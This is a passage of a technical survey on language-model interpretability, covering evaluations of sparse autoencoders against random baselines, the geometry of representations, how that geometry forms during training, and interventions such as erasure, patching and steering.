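In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in a passage had activated the latent.

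In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

The control helps to explain the result. In a network with random weights, "bank" still has the same embedding every time it occurs, so a latent can respond to that one token. Its description, "the word bank", would then be nearly perfect. Random layers need not destroy this structure. If a random matrix W multiplies a sum of feature directions, the result is

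W Σ_j z_j a_j = Σ_j z_j (W a_j),

which has the same sparse values along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random nonlinear layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

They did find a difference between the trained models and the random versions that did not show up in the interpretability scores. For each latent, they measured the entropy of its activation across different tokens. This is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The team treats entropy as only a rough sign of abstractness, since a latent could respond to many tokens without representing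 anything abstract.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers consider the results valid but think the labelling procedure partly explains them. This is compatible with the paper, which claims only that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

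### Recovering features from a known list

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

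When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

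A dictionary can miss so much and still reconstruct well because some features occur far more often than others. In the distribution the team used, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all occurrences. An SAE that learns only these has captured most of what affects its loss. If real models are similar, SAEs would tend to find common properties and miss the rare ones, which researchers are also least likely to think of themselves.

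The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because it has 20 features present in only 100 dimensions. The team's main dictionaries for Gemma have 160 latents active in 2,304 dimensions, so their directions interfere less. But the artificial features occur independently, while real ones are correlated. On another artificial benchmark that includes correlations, TopK again did best, and the other designs again reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly.

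### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations to compare trained SAEs with versions whose training they had partly restricted. One version kept its random dictionary directions throughout. Another could change them, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third kept a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

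They scored these on two tests besides reconstruction and interpretability. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well that latent predicts the class on its own. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

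The table shows the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline did so on every measure. The reported baseline scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and the first two came from different baselines. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

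The baseline that did best overall is also only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a learned feature to 0.31, the score for causal editing fell to 0.68 and the score for sparse probing to 0.64. The scores therefore depend on what the directions learn, but not very much.

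The scores are close partly because of the tests themselves. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often correlate by chance with the classes in a sparse probing task. In causal editing, an edit that does nothing gets about half marks because the other facts stay the same. In Llama 3 8B, one random dictionary explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49, while the fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.53. A test with such a small gap between failure and success can hardly show whether a dictionary is good or bad.

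### Tests with a known answer

These results weaken the usual scores as evidence that an SAE has found a model's own dimensions. They do not show that it has found none, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also questions the scores. It audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and finds that two of its measures should not be used at all and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed.

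The best replies come from tasks where researchers already know what the model should represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out how a small model does this. When Makelov and colleagues tried to control the answer by changing a few latents, a dictionary of fixed random directions did much worse than trained dictionaries. Heap and colleagues mention a similar result for chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one.

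Trained dictionaries clearly contain something that random ones lack, at least in these cases. But the researchers could show this only because they could specify in advance what to look for. An SAE can suggest a property nobody had thought of, but researchers then have to test it with interventions and baselines, as they would any other direction.

The suggestions also vary from one SAE to the next. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If two SAEs describe the same activations about equally well, a latent that appears in only one of them is weak evidence for a dimension of the model itself.

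### Straight directions and curved features

SAEs are also built on the assumption that features are straight directions. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis would justify this assumption for all features, and the weak form for only some. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify a method such as SAEs.

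The survey lists several counterexamples to the strong form besides the circles of days and months. Researchers found spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions and for the periodic table. In a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, a token's position in the sequence affected a vector's length but not its direction, so cosine similarity, which ignores length, would not detect it.

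Researchers found no linear representation for some relations. In two language models, a linear map could take a country to its capital, but not a company to its chief executive. Linear maps worked for the relations whose word pairs often occur together in the training data, so co-occurrence may affect whether a linear representation forms.

The results also depend on the layer, and nobody has explained why. The theory covers only the last layer, but experiments usually find straight directions most clearly in the middle layers. Most of the non-linear examples come from the last layer.

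A dictionary of straight directions can still reconstruct a curve. Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1 in two coordinates. Since latents cannot be negative, four directions are enough to reconstruct the months, a positive and a negative one for each coordinate. A month 30° from the first coordinate then needs 0.87 of one direction and 0.5 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ. With a separate direction for each month, it needs only one latent with a value of 1, for a penalty of λ. A large dictionary will therefore tend to contain twelve separate latents, each with an accurate label such as "February". The list of latents does not show that the months have an order. Finding the order requires comparing the dictionary directions, where neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87.

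An autoencoder would learn the same dictionary whether the months are twelve separate features or twelve values of one curved feature. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder had a separate feature for each month. If a model instead calculated with a month's angle on the curve, the twelve latents would not show the dimension it was using.

### Concepts with many values

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MaxBench*, compared ten ways of representing concepts that have many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. Each method produced a shape in a model's activation space. The team picked random points s from this shape and moved the model's activation h towards them while it answered an unrelated prompt:

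h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

If the shape represents animals, the output should mention animals, and different points on the shape should lead to different kinds of animals. A language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, was fluent and followed the prompt, and the team measured how varied the values were. Each of the four scores runs from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

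In Gemma 3 1B, the average score over six concepts was 0.68 or 1.04 for a single direction, depending on the method, 0.99 for a set of SAE directions, and 1.54–1.59 for affine subspaces. These subspaces are flat regions of up to 16 dimensions that pass through the concept's average activation but not necessarily through the origin.

Most of their advantage came from this offset. Moving the subspaces back to the origin lowered the scores in all four models. In Gemma 3 1B, points scattered in random directions around the average scored 1.39, but this worked much less well in the other models. For a concept like "animal", where its region lies may therefore matter at least as much as the directions along which animals differ.

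The benchmark understates what the SAE directions can do, because the team used them without an offset. The team also chose latents by how well they detected the concept, which may not find the ones that best control the output. Two of the benchmark's four authors, Mueller and Belinkov, had argued together with Arad in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right features.

The days of the week allow a direct comparison with a curve, which the team fitted through the average activation for each day.

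| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve did clearly better than the flat regions only in the largest model, and in Llama it did worse than every flat region. These results do not show that models need curves to represent days. A flat region of two or more dimensions can contain a circle, so the two kinds of shape often lead to similar points.

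The affine subspaces and the curve also start from examples of a named concept, so they cannot replace SAEs for discovering concepts. Besides the SAE, only one method in the comparison learned from general text. It divides the activation space into many regions, each with its own centre and a few directions. It scored 1.40 in Gemma 3 1B, well above the SAE, but only 0.32 on days of the week in Llama. The team also still needed labelled examples to find each concept's region.

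## How the space forms during training

Most of the measurements so far come from fully trained models. Repeating them at successive checkpoints shows how the geometry arose, including whether each distinction developed slowly or appeared in a quick step. If the quick steps are spread out over training, the overall change can still look gradual. This happens in one kind of network that is simple enough to solve exactly.

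### Broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks that learn the properties of things. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network predicts its properties as

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where W₁ and W₂ are two layers of weights. Training adjusts both layers to reduce the squared error. The network has no nonlinear functions, so a single layer with the weights W₂W₁ would give the same outputs. The extra layer changes only how the network learns.

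In an example much like theirs, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. This table counts the properties that each pair has in common:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
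| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One can find its eigenmodes the same way as for co-occurrence tables. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has eigenvalue 3. The patterns that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose both have eigenvalue 1. The square roots of these eigenvalues (2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1) are the singular values of the original list of items and properties. A singular value measures how much of the data a distinction accounts for. The animal–plant distinction has a larger singular value than the canary–salmon and oak–rose distinctions because more items and properties follow it.

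If the weights start out very small, the strength a of each distinction in the network grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is its singular value and τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow at first because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other's, and both are tiny. It speeds up as a increases and levels off as a approaches s. The time this takes is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is the starting strength. With ε = 0.001, the network needs 4.3τ to learn the animal–plant distinction and 6.9τ to separate canary from salmon. At 2.8τ, the first has reached 90% of its final strength and the second only 21%.

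A network with one layer follows τ da/dt = s − a instead. Starting from zero, all its distinctions reach 63% of their final strength after a time τ, whatever their singular values. The steps therefore depend on having more than one layer as well as on the data.

The two-layer network makes temporary mistakes during training. When it can tell animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon, it gives the salmon a score of about 0.5 for flying, the average of the correct scores for the two animals. The salmon's score starts near 0, which is correct, and returns to 0 only when the network learns to tell the two animals apart. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, although nobody has told them so.

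The theory also gives a condition for a category to form at all. Suppose that K_o items tend to share K_f properties, in a world of N_o items and N_f properties. The network learns the category only if

SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With an SNR of 1, 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties passes with a value of 1.26. One of 30 items and 30 properties fails with 0.71.

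Saxe and colleagues show that broad distinctions have larger singular values whenever the data come from a branching tree of categories, so the order is not limited to small examples. But a transformer has nonlinear layers and learns from text rather than lists of properties. The theory therefore gives a reason to look for steps in language models, but only evidence from their checkpoints can show whether the steps occur.

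### How many dimensions a model uses

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how the spread of activations changes during training. They used a measure called RankMe, or effective rank. If p_i is the share of the variance on principal component i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

If two components each account for half the variance, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, the effective rank is 1.38, since the second component contributes little. If a thousand components account for equal shares, the effective rank is 1,000.

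The team applied this to the last layer's activations at the final token of web texts, using checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The loss (the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token) fell almost continuously, but the effective rank changed in three phases. It first collapsed while the training procedure was still increasing the size of its adjustments. The models' outputs were repetitive during this phase. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as variance became concentrated in the directions that were already strong. In OLMo-2-7B, it may have grown and shrunk again late in training. Intermediate layers showed the same three phases.

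The phases also roughly matched changes in what the models could do. During the expansion, their predictions increasingly agreed with counts of short word sequences in the training data, and agreement peaked towards the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues describe these findings as primarily correlational, so the findings do not show that compression caused the improvement.

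A small artificial model reproduced all three phases, but only if some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. It separated the common tokens first. When it later had to separate the rare ones, it reused directions it already had, and the strongest directions grew fastest. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, directions also grow in proportion to their current strength. However, when Li and colleagues trained their small model on squared error, as Saxe and colleagues had done, its space only expanded. The older theory may therefore explain why some distinctions come first, but not the later compression.

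Post-training, the training after the main phase, also changed the effective rank. Li and colleagues followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through three stages. The rank rose while the model learned from example responses to instructions, and rose again while it learned from pairs of responses in which one was preferable. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. After reinforcement learning, the model did better on a mathematics test when it had 16 attempts at each problem but worse when it had 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

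None of these changes shows which meanings the model stores. An effective rank of 2 could come from gender and size, or from punctuation and the language of the text, and a model could replace one pair with the other without changing the rank. Random noise that varies equally in every direction has the highest possible effective rank but carries no meaning. The measure also depends on the scale of the coordinates, as cosines do. Stretching one of two equally variable coordinates by a factor of 3 multiplies its variance by 9, which lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.38 without losing any information.

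### Removing the strongest directions

Li and colleagues also tested whether a few directions are enough for a model to answer questions. They removed either the strongest principal components or all the others, then measured accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question.

| Model | Unchanged | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Only top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
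| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

With only their ten strongest directions, the models did about as well as guessing, which would score about 0.25. Removing those ten directions instead left their scores about the same.

Two or three components can summarise the emotions or scales that people selected, but this doesn't mean that a model could work with so few dimensions. A plot of the first two principal components may show directions that the model hardly needs for its answers. The compression phase is also harder to interpret, because it concentrates variance in strong directions, and on SciQ the model didn't need the ten strongest.

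The test also does not show that the model needs every remaining direction. Li and colleagues chose directions by variance, and a small subspace chosen for its effect on the answers might do much better.

### When training acts on a concept

Tracking a particular concept requires a different measure. Researchers can fit a probe at every checkpoint, but the probe's accuracy shows only that the concept has become readable, not whether training is shaping it at that point. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proposes Concept Energy, which is intended to measure whether training is shaping the concept.

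They start from the gradient g of the loss, a list of numbers for how quickly the loss would change if each coordinate of an activation changed. They then take the k directions that a probe uses to read the concept, and calculate how much of the squared gradient lies along them:

π = Σ |Uᵀg|² / Σ |g|².

Here U contains the k directions, and both sums run over many positions in a set of texts. In a space with d dimensions, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. The team therefore calculates

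OE = log₂( π / (k/d) ),

and then subtracts the same quantity for a control probe trained on random word labels, the kind of control that also defines selectivity:

Concept Energy = OE_real − OE_control.

For example, ten directions out of 1,000 should capture 1% of the squared gradient by chance. If the concept's directions capture 8%, the concept's OE is 3. If the control's directions capture 2%, the control's OE is 1. The Concept Energy is then 2, meaning the concept's share is four times the control's.

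Wang and colleagues studied 12 properties at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics such as how common a word is, four concerned grammar, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. For each property, they compared when Concept Energy reached its first clear peak with when the probe's selectivity rose most steeply. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B.

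This order depends on how one dates the energy. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and a curve with several peaks is likely to have an early one. The team also tried dating the energy by its highest peak and by the point at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated. The table shows how many properties had energy that came before the rise in selectivity, at about the same time, or after it.

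| Date of the energy | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of total energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The evidence supports a first burst of training pressure on a concept before probes can read it well, but not the idea that this pressure ends before the concept becomes readable. For some properties, the energy rose again long after selectivity had levelled off, which may mean they need continued reinforcement.

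Behaviour can change later still. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the energy peak and the steepest rise in selectivity both fell around step 300, but the model's choices between right and wrong verbs improved fastest at about step 1,400. Part of this delay may come from the probe, which may have relied at first on the last word before the verb and only later on the actual subject. That word alone predicts the verb's number with 85% accuracy, and the probe did not exceed this until roughly step 1,000.

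Information can also remain in a model's activations after the model's predictions stop matching it. Early in training, the models' predictions came close to word frequencies, at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, but probes could still read them from the activations. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy likewise measures how sensitive the loss is to certain directions, and is not evidence that the model uses the concept. They tested only two models from one family.

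### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Fitting a sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint avoids having to name the concept in advance, but makes features hard to track across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that each autoencoder numbers its features separately, and that matching them is error-prone because the dictionaries partly differ. A feature that seems to appear at step 5,000 might be one that the previous autoencoder missed.

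A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several checkpoints at once. Its encoder combines the activations of all checkpoints θ for the same token into one list of feature values,

z = f( Σ_θ W_enc^θ h^θ + b_enc ),

and each checkpoint has its own decoder,

ĥ^θ = W_dec^θ z + b_dec^θ.

Feature 500 therefore has the same value for a given token at every checkpoint, but the direction and length of its decoder vector can change. If the feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, training pushes the length there towards zero, because a longer vector would make the reconstruction worse and add to the penalty on active features. The length thus indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

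In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features existed in the random initial weights, which fits the finding that autoencoders extract interpretable latents from random networks. These initial features weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then faded. Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000 and lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

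Around the same step, most features also turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. After that, they rotated more slowly. A semantic axis or probe fitted to the final model could therefore fail at step 500 even if the model already represented the property it measures, so researchers have to fit a new one at each checkpoint.

Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training, so much of the geometry seems to appear almost at once on an ordinary time axis. The same change looks drawn out on the logarithmic axis that researchers usually prefer. Ge and colleagues found that some features built up slowly and others appeared abruptly. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to checkpoints and reported clear thresholds in training time and model size at which semantic features emerge.

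Some jumps during training may come only from the choice of measure, but *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites studies in which jumps still appeared with continuous measures.

### From single tokens to grammar

Later features tend to be more complex. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help continue a repeated sequence arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, such a feature is active at the next "Ada" and helps predict "Lovelace". This order makes sense because the mechanism for repetition depends on information about preceding tokens.

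Across features in general, more complex ones tend to peak later in training, but only weakly. Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from Pythia-160M from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, so timing accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied features that affect subject–verb agreement in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from models with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across the set. If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the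 feature matters mainly at the first checkpoint.

Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The table lists some of the features and their shares at three checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
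| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints, but the features behind it did. Someone looking only at the test score might conclude that the model had finished learning agreement after 4 billion tokens.

In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features from early in training often worked in only one language. Later features responded to the same construction in several languages, such as relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features for grammatical agreement than at earlier checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the rest, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and parentheses.

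The evidence for the move towards abstraction rests partly on judgement. The researchers labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most, and could not interpret many of the early ones. They also selected checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed, and estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn.

The design of a crosscoder could also make a slow change look like a replacement. Suppose a feature responds to "woman" early in training and slowly comes to respond to other nouns for people. For any given token, the crosscoder must give the feature the same value at every checkpoint, so the crosscoder can't represent the widening directly. It might instead show one feature fading while another grows.

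### New geometry from a prompt

Some of the geometry doesn't come directly from training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* that a long enough prompt can rearrange a model's representations of familiar words while its weights stay fixed.

Researchers placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then took a random walk between neighbouring words and listed each word they reached. They gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B and averaged its recent activations for each word. As the list grew longer, the first two principal components of these averages began to reproduce the grid's layout. In another test, the words were arranged in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's activations for the two words were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, as in the ring.

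To measure the change, the team used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours in the prompt's layout:

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij |h_i − h_j|²,

where A_ij is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose that four words form a ring and sit at the corners of a square with sides of length √2. If their order round the square matches the ring, the four squared distances are 2 each and add up to 8. If two adjacent words swap places, two of the distances become diagonals and the total rises to 12. (The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles both totals.) The energy would also be zero if all the words were at the same point, so the team repeated the measurement with standardised activations and got similar but noisier results.

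The energy fell as the prompt grew, and shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then quickly, a pattern that did not match simple copying of neighbours from earlier in the prompt. So even within a single prompt, a space can form gradually by one measure while performance suddenly starts to improve much faster.

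Park and colleagues prove that if activations minimise this energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the patterns that vary most slowly from neighbour to neighbour. On a ring, these are the same sine and cosine waves that place the months in a circle. Park and colleagues suggest that the model does something like searching for the lowest-energy arrangement. A simpler process might also contribute. Neighbours on the grid are next to each other in the prompt, so attention could make their activations more similar just by mixing in information from nearby words.

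Training still limits what a prompt can do. When the team shuffled the days of the week and arranged them in a new ring, the model did learn to follow the new order. But the first two components kept the calendar order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, so a plot of the first two alone would have missed the change.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the rearrangement in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, but for some models and layouts the structure formed early and then deteriorated. A model that has built this structure from its prompt may still have trouble using it, as the title indicates.

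## Whether the model uses the space when it generates text

The remaining layers determine whether a structure in a model's activations affects the text, so researchers have to intervene on the structure to test whether the model uses it.

### From an activation to a prediction

Suppose researchers add a small change δ to an activation in a middle layer. The last activation then changes by roughly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each coordinate of the last activation responds to each coordinate of the earlier one. The score of token y, which the model uses to calculate the token's probability, changes by roughly u_y·Jδ.

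In a toy model with two coordinates, J might have the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). A change of (1, 0) moves the last activation by (1, 0.5). With the output vectors (2, 2) and (−1, 3) from the earlier examples, the first token's score rises by 3 and the second's by 0.5. A change of (0, 1) has no effect. If a property lay along the second coordinate, a probe could read it perfectly, but the next token would not depend on it.

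Real models can have such directions for several reasons. The information may be left over from a step the model has finished, or it may accompany something the model does use. It may also matter only for a later token, since attention at later positions can read from this one. Because J depends on the text, a direction with no effect in one prompt can have a large effect in another.

Many published structures have not yet been tested this way. For example, Goodfire traced how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B move along a curved surface of emotions as the model reads a story sentence by sentence. The story's emotional course can be read from the activations, but the article reports no interventions, so we don't know whether the model uses this information to continue the story.

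### Erasing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's activations to see whether its predictions got worse. They fitted a linear probe with weights w and subtracted each activation's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w.

Removing the direction w = (1, 1) changes the toy activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3) to (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−2, 2), which all score 0. Other directions may still carry information about the property, so the team fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer detect the property. Deleting enough directions of any kind will harm a model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

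How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property harmed the model's performance. In a smaller example of the same mismatch, removing the directions for depth hardly changed the predictions of Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching transformers.

If erasing a property does more damage than erasing random directions, the model depended on something in the erased directions. That could be the property itself or something correlated with it. For example, erasing the direction of a probe for good service in restaurant reviews could also remove some information about the food. If erasure does no damage, the model did not need the linear copy of the property in that layer. It might still have a nonlinear copy, or recompute the property in a later layer from other positions.

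Zero is not always a neutral value. If activations normally score between 5 and 7 on a direction, a score of 0 is an extreme value that the later layers have never received. Replacing the score with its average instead of zero avoids this problem.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Patching uses values that the model itself produced. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as questions about the day after Monday and the day after Thursday, and save the activations. They then rerun the first input, replacing its activation at one layer and position with the one from the second. If the answer changes from Tuesday to Friday, the activation there carried information that determined the answer.

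This identifies a place but not a direction. To test a direction w, researchers swap only the component along it:

h′ = h_A + ((w·h_B − w·h_A) / |w|²) w.

Let h_A be (3, 1) and h_B be (−1, 3). With the two output vectors above, h_A gives the first token a probability above 99.9%, and h_B gives the second token a probability of 99.8%. Replacing h_A with h_B therefore reverses the prediction. Replacing only h_A's component along (1, 1) with h_B's gives (2, 0), and the first token still has a probability of 99.8%, so this direction does not determine the prediction.

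*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows that a successful swap along one direction can also mislead. Suppose that the first coordinate tracks a property but has no effect on the output, while the second coordinate affects the output but is 0 for every normal input. Two inputs that differ in the property have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Replacing the first activation's component along (1, 1) with the second's gives (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now −1, a value that no normal input produces. Someone who saw only the changed output would conclude that the model uses the property along (1, 1), even though the property has no effect on the output for normal inputs.

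### Why steering often fails

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation,

h′ = h + αs,

where α sets the strength. The vector s is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. If the output changes in the intended way, the model can respond to that direction. This was the logic of the spillover experiments with semantic axes. It does not follow that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering, and the inference weakens as α grows. Training adjusted the later layers only to activations that text produces, so their response to an activation far outside that range may reveal little about ordinary use. Comparing s with random vectors of the same length helps to rule out a general disturbance, but cannot show that the steered activation is one the model would ever reach.

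Steering is often unreliable. Earlier work found that the same vector could help on some questions and have no effect or the opposite effect on others. Strong steering could also make the text worse. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated the causes of this unreliability using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

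Braun found two geometric properties that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. The first is how closely the training examples agree in direction. Each example pairs an answer that shows the behaviour with one that does not, and the difference between their activations is a steering vector for that example. The differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average, so it represents neither well. The second property is how clearly the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction.

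Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. That fits the results, but examples could also disagree because they are noisy, or because a label such as "agreeable" covers several different behaviours. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, which makes it harder to say that a behaviour has a single direction.

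### Counting towards a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a structure and traces much of the computation involving it. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue one, a model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits. The model receives tokens rather than characters, and it isn't given the width. Claude 3.5 Haiku still placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line, for every width tested between 15 and 150 characters.

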